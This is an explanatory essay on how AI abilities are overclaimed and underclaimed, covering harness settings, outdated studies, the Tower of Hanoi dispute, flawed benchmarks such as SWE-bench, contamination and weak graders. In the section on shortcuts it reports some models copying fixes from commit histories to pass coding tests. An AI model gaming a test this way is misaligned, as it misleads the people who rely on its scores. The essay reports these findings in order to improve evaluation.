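# Whether capability evaluation and forecasting can prevent misjudging AI abilities

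## What does it mean to misjudge an AI system's abilities?

People misjudge an artificial intelligence (AI) system when they believe something false about what it can do. They may overclaim, by stating or implying that a system can do more than it can, or underclaim, by stating or implying that current systems can do less than they can. Companies partly rely on these beliefs to decide what to deploy, and governments to decide what to regulate, so either mistake can lead to bad decisions.

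Researchers try to prevent or correct these mistakes by testing existing systems, studying their internal workings and forecasting what later systems will do. All three methods require some agreement on what an ability is and what would count as evidence that a system has or lacks it.

### What a test tests

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a given text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and the most capable ones at any given time are called frontier models. A model usually runs inside other software, called a scaffold or harness, that gives it the task, stores its notes, runs tools for it and lets it try again after an error. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had frontier models write their own harnesses. Scores ranged from zero to near the maximum,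 though that range reflects differences between the models as well as between the harnesses. Whoever runs the test also chooses settings, such as how many tokens the model may write and whether its earlier reasoning stays available to it. The tasks usually come from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.

A score therefore describes a model, a scaffold and settings together, and changing the scaffold can change the score substantially. The ARC Prize foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games whose goals the player has to discover. In 2026, its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model. Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. It scored 99.9% for $19,000 with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between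 requests and condenses long conversations.

This one benchmark led to both kinds of misjudgement. Press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had been tested with the standard harness, so the apparent gain came partly from Astra's different harness. The like-for-like comparison, 62.7% against 7.8%, still shows a very large gain. The technology news site The Next Web admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had made the same comparison as the other reports. Sol's low score misled in the opposite direction. On one of the games, no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, yet according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol solved all six levels once its reasoning carried over and long conversations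 were condensed. Anyone who took the leaderboard as proof that Sol could not play that game would have underestimated it. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, takes a similar view. The Decoder reported that he accepts general-purpose settings open to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

### Performance and capability

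A system's capability is what it could do under some achievable set-up, whether or not it does so in a particular test. Its performance is what it did in that test. The distinction comes from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky separated what speakers know from what they actually say. For example, a native speaker who slips and says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) applied the distinction to machines, starting from how psychologists study creatures that cannot explain themselves. Infants may drop their favourite toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they are ignorant of gravity. When experimenters show them an object floating without support, they stare at it measurably longer than at one resting on a surface. Sometimes the failure persists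 under a fairer test. A chimpanzee called Nim lived with a human family and had lessons in American Sign Language, which did not require him to speak, but he never acquired the grammar. This is much stronger evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for human language than the observation that they do not talk.

Firestone asked researchers to treat machines with the same care by imposing human limits on the machine, imposing the machine's limits on people, or fitting the task to each. One of his examples concerns image classifiers that had to pick from a fixed list of labels and so could not answer "black and white swirls". They labelled patterns of visual noise, with high confidence, as a "crossword puzzle" or an "armadillo", which looked to many researchers like proof that they saw nothing the way people do. When Zhou and Firestone limited people's answers in the same way, people chose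 the machine's label more often than chance would predict.

Firestone also identified a failure that he thought was real. Image networks of a common type, trained to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Neither eyesight nor a restricted list of answers could explain this, and Firestone concluded that the difference was deep, though he granted that another test might reverse that conclusion. Kim and colleagues, who had run the experiment, attributed the failure to the networks' purely one-way flow of information, without feedback. But Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, concluded from their own study of visual reasoning tasks that feedback might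 not be necessary. Even this unusually well-supported negative finding was about particular networks trained in a particular way.

Firestone's "competence" is not quite the same as capability. Competence refers to internal knowledge, and Firestone was asking whether machines resemble human minds. Capability refers only to what a system can be brought to do, so a tester can establish it without settling whether the system understands anything. Comparing a machine with humans also requires an accurate picture of human performance. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Buckner, 2019) uses "anthropofabulation" to mean the habit of scoring other creatures and machines against an inflated picture of human competence. A machine that falls short of an expert's best performance may still do as well as most people usually do.

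### Why the two errors need different evidence

A claim about ability is either positive or negative, and either true or false, which gives four outcomes.

| Claim | The system has the ability | The system lacks the ability |
|---|---|---|
| "It can do this" | True positive claim | False positive claim: overclaiming |
| "It cannot do this" | False negative claim: underclaiming | True negative claim |

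Claims that a system can or cannot do a kind of task need different evidence because they have different logical forms. Let $p(s)$ be the system's success rate under set-up $s$, and let $\tau$ be the rate that someone requires before granting the ability. "It can" means that $p(s) \ge \tau$ for at least one achievable $s$. "It cannot" means that $p(s) < \tau$ for every achievable $s$. One set-up that reaches $\tau$ is therefore enough to prove the positive claim. A long and varied list of failed set-ups makes the negative claim more believable but cannot prove it, because an untried prompt or tool might do better. The strength of a negative claim thus depends on the quality of the elicitation, which is the work of drawing out a model's best performance.

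A single failure is even weaker evidence about a system's abilities. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists some ordinary explanations for a wrong answer: the model's output varies from run to run, the question was ambiguous, or the scoring program misread the reply. On this view, one failed item is not yet enough to establish why the model failed.

An AI system can answer test questions correctly without having the ability the test is meant to measure. It may have guessed, which gives the right answer a quarter of the time on questions with four options, although the chance of guessing ten in a row is only about one in a million. Its training data may have contained the answers, a problem known as contamination. It may also have used a shortcut. Melanie Mitchell's *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* describes a system that classified skin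 cancers correctly from photographs but used the presence of a ruler as an important cue, since photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. Its correct answers therefore did not show that it could recognise cancer from the skin.

Even a valid success does not show that a system is reliable. If a system succeeds on its only attempt, its true success rate might be as low as 5%, since one in twenty such systems would succeed on a single attempt. Some researchers therefore include reliability in the definition of a capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if average performance, over a range of questions and prompts, stays significantly above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. This definition raises $\tau$ and requires repeated trials, but a tester still needs to find only one set-up that meets the standard.

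It is also an open question how far an AI system's success on one task generalizes to others. In people, related abilities occur together, so an observer who sees someone solve a university mathematics problem can safely assume that the person can add. Firestone mentions machines of his day that easily solved college-level problems but could fail on $1+1+1+1+1+1+1$.

### One puzzle, two results

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $N$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^N - 1$ moves, so ten disks take 1,023 moves and fifteen take 32,767.

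*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on this and similar puzzles, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. Performance collapsed beyond a certain number of disks, and at roughly the same point even when the researchers supplied the complete solving algorithm. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked for a short program that prints the solution for fifteen disks, rather than a list of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens each. An ordinary code interpreter, used as a tool, can then run the program to print the 32,767 moves.

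The failure at fifteen disks shows very little about the model's ability. The token limit leaves fewer than two tokens per move, and each move has to name at least a disk and a destination and be separated from the next, so a complete list would hardly fit however capable the model was. Smaller puzzles are more informative because their solutions fit comfortably. Ten disks, for example, take 1,023 moves. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would finish ten disks without a mistake in about 36% of attempts, and fifteen disks practically never. A collapse at sizes that fit the limit therefore supports the claim that the model does not reliably carry out long sequences of steps without tools, but not the claim that it cannot solve the puzzle.

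The success shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet can solve the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks when it has an interpreter. It is weak evidence about how well the model plans in unfamiliar problems, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise and the training data almost certainly contained its solution many times. The tests were also preliminary, and the comment leaves full validation to future work. A company whose software lets the model run code should care more about whether the model can write a working program, while a researcher who wants to know how long a chain of reasoning stays accurate should care more about whether it can list the moves correctly.

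### The case against underclaiming

Most warnings about misjudging AI have concerned hype, but Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argued that attempts to avoid hype often replace overly optimistic claims with overly pessimistic ones. He was writing about natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, where a series of studies had shown that widely used models were far more brittle than their published successes suggested. Researchers became more careful, which Bowman welcomed, but many also became more pessimistic than their results supported, for instance by citing the failures of old models as if they applied to new ones.

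Bowman wrote that overclaiming can encourage reckless deployment in settings where errors do serious harm. It also damages the field's credibility, which reduces its funding and its influence on those who use its systems. Underclaiming damages credibility too. Suppose that a company screens job applications with a biased model. Critics may be tempted to say that the model does not really understand language, hoping that the company will drop it. But the company can see that the model works for its own purposes, so it has little reason to trust those critics and may ignore them when they correctly say that the model discriminates. Bowman offers this as reasoning about incentives and cites no study of how companies react. The reasoning is still plausible, particularly where the people harmed are not the ones running the system.

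Bowman also argued that misjudging present systems leaves societies unable to prepare for the effects of more capable ones. He took seriously the worry that highly capable AI could be catastrophic, though he said none of the arguments for it were conclusive, and he pointed out that accuracy matters either way. If the worry is justified, research priorities should change quickly. If it rests on a misunderstanding, correcting that would free a lot of money (one foundation alone had spent over $200 million on such risks) and lower the chance that regulation stifles a useful technology.

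Besides more careful writing and reviewing, Bowman named three remedies. Better evaluation would make positive claims more credible; he noted that it is rational to distrust impressive scores as long as they keep ending in disappointment. Better analysis tools, which researchers could apply to each new model without rebuilding them, would shorten the time they rely on findings about older models. Better forecasting would help researchers check claims about progress and prepare tests before models gain new abilities. In 2021, forecasting work was at an early stage and mostly predicted a model's error on its training task rather than what the model could do. Bowman expected these improvements to reduce hype as well as underclaiming, but he still regarded sloppy communication as the core of the problem, and better measurement alone does not fix that.

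He added a caution about evaluation in a footnote, citing *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021). The paper is about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Its title comes from a children's book in which a Muppet visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, and they thought a benchmark of "general" ability was just as impossible. GLUE, a well-known benchmark of "general language understanding", grew out of an informal survey of colleagues that produced 30 proposals. Its makers kept eight or nine tasks, filtering largely on practical grounds such as licensing and awkward formats, without a theory of what understanding consists of to guide the choice. Yet when a Microsoft model passed the human score on GLUE's successor in January 2021, the company called it "an important milestone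 toward general AI".

Raji and colleagues argue that adding more tasks would not fix this, just as adding more rooms would not complete the museum. They were criticizing overclaiming, but their argument applies equally to low scores. If a benchmark does not represent language understanding, failing it is poor evidence that a system lacks it. They recommended keeping benchmarks, but only for concrete, well-defined tasks. For broader questions, they recommended methods that give more detail than a total score, such as sorting a system's errors by type, auditing its results for separate groups of people, and removing one component at a time to see what each contributes.

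## Why do published studies understate what current systems can do?

Studies of AI systems go out of date quickly because companies release new models during the months it takes to run tests and get a paper through review. A finding about a 2023 model stays true of that model, but writers underclaim when they say, or let readers assume, that it holds for current systems. Bowman described this habit in NLP research, along with two others: treating a philosophical argument about meaning as a prediction of behaviour, and quoting scores from tests made up only of questions that a model got wrong.

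### Old failures cited against new models

SQuAD is a benchmark in which a model reads a passage and answers questions about it. In 2017, Jia and Liang wrote a simple program that added distracting text to the passages. People were not confused by it, but many of the best models of the time were. Bowman collected the scores of these and later models, on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives partial credit for partly correct answers:

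| Model | Year | Original questions | First altered set | Second altered set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Within two years, newer models had cut the errors on the altered sets roughly in half. ReasoNet had lost 42 points on the first altered set, and XLNet still lost 20. Yet in 2020, an award-winning paper by Linzen cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems" in general, when it could fairly have described a serious problem that was shrinking. Jia and Liang's models did not use pretraining (first training a model on a large body of general text), which had since become standard.

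Bowman also looked at ten analyses of pretrained models presented at a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT, released in 2018. The median lag between a model's release and its analysis was nearly three years. He accepted that careful analysis takes time and that researchers have reasons to stay with a familiar model. But some newer models were so similar to BERT that the same methods should have worked on them unchanged, and the results could have been very different. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. Anyone surveying these papers compares the newest systems' successes with older systems' weaknesses, and may wrongly conclude that the successes are not real.

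### Arguments about meaning

In 2020, Bender and Koller argued that a model trained only to predict text has access only to the form of language, and therefore cannot learn its meaning, even in principle. Bowman found this convincing if "meaning" is the relation between language and the world outside it, which is one common definition. On that definition, the argument does not predict how well a model will do at tasks that consist entirely of text. A translation system that built a detailed internal model of the world from text alone, and used it to interpret every sentence, would still be working without meaning in this sense. The argument also does not support strong predictions about models that learn from images as well as text.

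Other researchers nevertheless cited the argument as if it were a finding about performance. One group used it to support the claim that language models succeed by exploiting biased patterns in their data. Another used it to motivate a new training technique that still trained the model on text alone, and so could not have solved the problem Bender and Koller described. A reader can accept their conclusion and still expect a language model to pass a difficult written exam.

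### Tests made only of failures

To make an adversarially collected test set, researchers ask people to write questions that a model answers live, usually with a reward for finding mistakes. They keep only the questions the model got wrong. The resulting test can be hard and useful, but that model scores zero on it by construction, whether it would fail half of all ordinary questions or one in a million.

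Other models' scores depend heavily on how similar their mistakes are to the target's. If $A$ is the target and $B$ is another model, then $B$'s expected score is

$$P(B \text{ is right} \mid A \text{ is wrong}).$$

Suppose both models answer 95% of ordinary questions correctly. $B$ then scores 95% on the adversarial set if its mistakes are unrelated to $A$'s, but only 20% if it repeats 80% of $A$'s mistakes, even though its accuracy on ordinary questions is the same in both cases.

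Even careful, well-qualified people can fail such tests. Many questions about language have debatable answers, so such a person will sometimes disagree with the majority, and would score zero on a set made up only of the questions where they disagreed. Bowman concluded that absolute scores on adversarial sets are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities", though he left open whether the sets can be used to rank models. Some authors cited these scores without mentioning how the questions had been chosen. One paper, for example, used results from an adversarial set to claim that language models ignore negation.

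*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of very difficult academic questions, has a similar problem because it includes only questions that leading models had failed. Those models' low scores at its release were largely a result of this selection and a poor measure of their academic knowledge. Later models' scores are more informative because nobody selected the questions to defeat them. Even so, a score of 40% would not mean that a model knows 40% of what experts know.

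Keeping only the questions that models fail also concentrates mistakes in the answer key. When the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer appears to fail, so the question passes the filter. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key and that models correctly answer 80% of the rest. The sound questions that pass the filter make up 19% of all submissions, but nearly all the faulty ones pass too, so about a fifth of the finished test is faulty. This may have happened with *Humanity's Last Exam*, which cites a July 2025 analysis by the research organisation FutureHouse. The analysis estimated that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. If that is right, a perfect chemist or biologist would score only about 70% on those questions.

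### How far behind is the research literature?

Bowman worked from examples and small samples, so he could not say how common these problems were across AI research. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured one of the problems on a large scale, mainly in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They searched an academic database for papers on language models dated from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303. They then used a language model to select, from titles and abstracts, 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task and reported numerical results, and they checked a sample of its decisions by hand.

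One study compared the strongest model tested in each paper with the strongest model publicly available at the time of the test. It measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Among the 12,668 papers that the study could score, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by 4.07 points with each year of publication. About 17% of papers tested the best model available. Of 3,868 papers from 2026, 185 tested nothing newer than GPT-3.5, although most of these named only "ChatGPT", which the study counted as GPT-3.5.

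The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text stated when the tests took place. For the others, the authors generally assumed a date 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay instead raised the median gap from 10.45 points to 14.84, and assuming a year lowered it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median was 3.52. These papers are not typical, since medical researchers give dates far more often than coding researchers, and researchers who record the date may also choose their models more carefully. But only the 3.52 figure avoids guessed dates, so the headline figure of 10.45 may well be too high for the literature as a whole.

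A paper on an old model is less misleading if its conclusion names the model. Gringras and Salahshoor estimated that 52.5% of abstracts, give or take about five percentage points, instead drew conclusions about "AI" in general. The odds that an abstract did so rose by 23% a year. Abstracts also left out important settings. Many recent models have an optional extended reasoning mode, but only 2.2% of abstracts about such models, and 21.2% of full texts, stated whether the researchers had used it.

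The audit does not show how many of these papers reached false conclusions, because the authors did not repeat any of the studies with newer models. They acknowledge that a paper can test an old model and still be right. If a paper reports that AI cannot read heart traces after testing only an old model, for example, the best current model might fail as well. The authors also expected papers with negative conclusions to lag further behind than positive ones, but found no clear difference. A favourable paper can also understate current ability, for instance if it reports a modest benefit from a model that companies have since greatly improved.

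The study also counted papers that tested a model at least 12 points behind the best, fell short in how they drew out or reported its abilities, and drew a general conclusion about AI without comparing the model with people. In fields where such a comparison would be expected, 8.9% of papers had all these problems. Readers could easily misapply these papers' conclusions to current systems, though an unknown number of the conclusions may still be true.

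### What survives of *The Illusion of Thinking*?

A study of recent models can also understate their ability if its test is flawed. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested models that were near the frontier in early 2025. It used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles that could be made gradually harder. Reasoning models beat ordinary ones at medium difficulty, but the accuracy of both kinds collapsed on the hardest versions. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. The paper suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Newspapers covered the study within days, and *The Guardian* ran an article titled "When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do".

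Lawsen (2025), who asked for a program instead of a list of moves in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the collapse came mainly from the design of the tests. One objection was that the models ran out of space or stopped early to avoid a very long answer. Someone who repeated the test had seen a model write that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to keep the answer short. Lawsen estimated that each move takes about ten tokens, so the study's limit of 64,000 tokens left room for 12 disks, or perhaps 13, but not for 15.

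But most models failed before nine disks. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, which is 4% of the limit. Lawsen acknowledged that models failed well below the limit and attributed this to their stopping early. In a revised paper, the Apple researchers dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks, but they also reported where the mistakes occurred. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves, and with ten disks, after about 100 of the 1,023 required. Stopping early would explain an unfinished list of moves, but not a wrong move near the beginning.

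The collapse also doesn't seem to be simply a matter of small, random errors adding up over a long answer. A fixed 2.5% chance of error on each move would explain a first error after about 40 moves, but a model with that error rate would complete the 31 moves for five disks less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost perfectly, so its moves apparently became less reliable as the number of disks grew. The Apple researchers also switched off the randomness with which DeepSeek-R1 normally chooses its words, and it still collapsed at eight disks.

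Lawsen had a much stronger objection to the River Crossing puzzle, in which several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is present. With three seats in the boat, there is no solution for six or more pairs. The Apple researchers had included such cases and counted the models' failure to solve them as errors. They later restricted the analysis to fewer than six pairs, but maintained that their conclusion stood because most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

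*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated parts of Apple's study and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable River Crossing puzzles. The model had little trouble with the two-seat boat, which works for up to three pairs, and it reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. The larger puzzle is long but repetitive, because two pairs can cross together, one pair can bring the boat back, and the same two trips can be repeated until everyone is across. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with three seats, where few sequences of crossings work. The early collapse on River Crossing that Apple found in the models it tested therefore does not apply to reasoning models in general.

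The Tower of Hanoi result held up better. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues kept each answer short by asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time, continuing from the position it had reached. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time in a simulated puzzle that blocked illegal moves and displayed the new position. Both models failed even earlier than when they wrote out the whole solution at once, often because they got stuck in loops. This evidence is weaker because the researchers ran each test only once, but the results still make it harder to blame the failures on answer length or the need to remember where the disks are.

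Several reasoning models of 2025 therefore probably could not reliably solve a Tower of Hanoi with more than about eight disks when they had to choose the moves themselves. This does not show that they faced fundamental barriers to reasoning. The same models could write a program that solves much larger puzzles, and *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built from language models that completed more than a million moves without a mistake. The Apple researchers object that tools hide the reasoning they wanted to examine, much as software would in an exam on integration by hand. Tests of unaided reasoning have good reason to forbid tools, but results from 2025 do not establish how well the much stronger models of late 2026 would do without them.

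### Would better reporting help?

Bowman proposed that anyone who describes a model's failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is significantly less capable than the best current models, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or a similar one. He deliberately proposed no such rule for successes, because developers try to preserve successes and fix failures in the next generation of models.

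The rule directly addresses the SQuAD citations and the adversarial test sets, and an author can follow it by adding one sentence. It would have helped less with the arguments over meaning, which don't report a test, or with unsolvable puzzles. A statement that satisfies its second part can also go out of date. The Apple researchers could correctly call their models frontier models in June 2025, but an author who repeats their finding in late 2026 has to check whether they still are. The rule therefore needs to apply to people who cite a study as well as to those who wrote it.

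Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist that covers successes as well as failures. In its core items, authors report the exact model version, the level of AI capability their claim is about, and whether reasoning was switched on. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that this takes about two sentences in the methods section. That would help specialists who compare studies, but many doctors and officials read only the abstract, so journals would also need to make sure the abstract matches these details. A checklist also can't give researchers the money or access to test a better model, so Gringras and Salahshoor want funders to pay for that too.

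Eval Factsheets and Evaluation Cards both propose similar standards for documenting evaluations. Standard records would make it easier to find out how a score was produced, but they would not stop someone from citing an old score as evidence about current systems.

There is no good evidence yet that any of these remedies changes what authors or readers claim. General claims about "AI" have become more common in abstracts since Bowman proposed his rule in 2021, though many authors in medicine or law have probably never heard of the rule. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in 2028, but any improvement in reporting by then may not be due to their VERSIO-AI checklist. Reporting was already improving before the checklist existed, with the share of papers that disclosed every relevant setting rising from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in early 2026. They acknowledge that they would need a separate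 study to link any change to the checklist. Such a study could have randomly chosen journals require the checklist, then compare their abstracts with those in other journals.

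## Why do test scores overstate ability, and can better tests prevent it?

A high score can mislead as easily as an outdated report of failure. The model may have seen the questions in training, taken a shortcut, or passed a lax check. Its developers may have tuned it to the test, or someone may have reported a single success as a reliable skill. Testers can detect all of these problems and fix most of them, but the fixes are expensive and sometimes introduce new errors.

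SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of programming ability, had several of these problems. It also had faults that made models look less capable than they were.

### How SWE-bench Verified went wrong

Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults in it. The model receives a fault report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the project's code from before the repair, and has to fix the fault. It can't see the tests that decide whether it passes, which come from the repair that the project's own programmers wrote. Some of those tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed, while others check that the change has not broken anything else.

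OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaner version of the original SWE-bench. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were causing the slow progress. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit in which at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts.

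They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems (about 82). In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description did not mention. For example, one problem asked for an improvement to a program that draws diagrams of code. Its tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

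All of these faults lower scores. The audit was very unlikely to find tests that accept wrong solutions, because OpenAI looked only at problems that o3 had trouble with, and o3 would usually have passed such tests. For the same reason, the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 problems make up about 16% of its 500.

### Contamination

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests unfairly required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description did not specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned this parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it, so the model had evidently learned about the later change during training, and remembering it helped the model pass.

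OpenAI looked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. Each model reproduced the original repair or exact wording from the description for some problems. Gemini did so when given only a problem's identification number. GPT-5 had the official solutions and might have revealed them, so a separate model checked the most serious cases for leaks.

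A model that can quote a solution has almost certainly seen it, but this does not show how much its score benefited. A model may also have seen a solution it cannot quote, since training can help it solve a problem without letting it recall the text. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but gave no figure for the effect. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* pointed out that the company may also have had a strategic interest in retiring a benchmark that could make its rivals look better. But one of the three models was OpenAI's own, and others also came to think poorly of the benchmark. Epoch AI, which had once described the error rate as relatively low, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

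If nobody could solve the 82 faulty problems from their descriptions alone, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. Yet Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% in September 2026, or about 485 problems, including at least 67 of the faulty ones. The model may have remembered the solutions or guessed which names a programmer would choose. The reviewers may also have been too quick to call some problems unsolvable. The score alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

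Researchers can better estimate the effect of contamination by testing models on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) cites such a test for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Scores dropped significantly on the new questions, probably because of contamination. Without such a comparison, it is unclear whether even a perfect score reflects ability. According to *GPT-6 Astra aces Korean college entrance exam* (The Korea Times, 2026), Astra scored 450 out of 450, but the questions and answers were already public. The newspaper added that rival models had faced the same conditions. However, their exposure may have differed, because a model with more recent training data is more likely to have seen the exam.

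One easy fix is to put a canary string (a unique sequence of characters) in every benchmark file, so that developers can find the files and leave them out of the training data. This works only if developers cooperate, and it misses copies without the string. Another is to generate new questions with a program, which works well for arithmetic and puzzles but less well for law or medicine.

Keeping questions private offers more protection but makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, nearly all private. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, the share was 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. According to Epoch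 AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), scores rose across the board, while the ranking of models stayed similar. The old version was therefore still a reasonable guide to which model was best, but it understated how much mathematics AI could do.

An AI company can also have access to private questions that its competitors can't see. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, so readers have to trust that it does not use them to improve its models.

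### Shortcuts and weak graders

Programming tests also contain shortcuts, like the rulers in the skin-cancer classifier's photographs. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from commit histories. A commit history records all changes to a project and can include the repair that the model is supposed to write.

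Testers can find such copying by reading the record of what the model did, then remove the later history and repeat the test. This takes little work, but finding shortcuts that nobody has thought of takes much more. Testers can also change details that should make no difference to a competent solver, such as the numbers or wording of a question, and see whether the score falls, provided that the new versions are otherwise no harder. Bean and colleagues warn, for example, that success on AIME, an American mathematics competition, does not predict success with larger numbers, because its problems use numbers that are easy to handle without a calculator.

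A weak grader accepts work that is wrong or incomplete. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, found this problem in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

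Many of the broken tasks had overly strict tests or vague descriptions, as in SWE-bench Verified. Others had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. A separate audit of the whole set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's totals also include tasks whose tests check too little. Without those, they are about 23% and 25%, near the top of that range. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark about five months after making it.

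Someone has to examine the solutions that passed a weak grader to find out which should have failed. The research organisation METR paid four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, to do this for SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected many of the solutions, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to the code.) Such reviewers are hard to find, and these four covered only 95 of the 500 problems.

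Careful grading takes a lot of expert work and still leaves errors. OpenAI needed more than 5,000 expert reviews to create SWE-bench Verified, and at least 82 faulty problems remained. AI agents can now do some of the checking. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' fault categories in 74% of cases, although the agents found fewer problems. OpenAI has experts write private tasks for its GDPval benchmark and has trained reviewers grade the results. The company calls this resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

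### Tuning to the test

Developers can inflate a score even if none of the test questions are in the training data. They try many versions of a model and keep those that do best on a benchmark, some of which were just lucky. Suppose a company tests 20 versions on the same 500 questions, and each has a true accuracy of 80%. If their mistakes are independent, the best version will score about 83% on average, but it would fall back to about 80% on new questions.

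The same thing can happen across a whole field. Bean and colleagues explain that as researchers compete on a popular benchmark, they come to prefer techniques that suit its tasks. The benchmark then becomes a worse guide to performance on other tasks, even when everyone acts in good faith.

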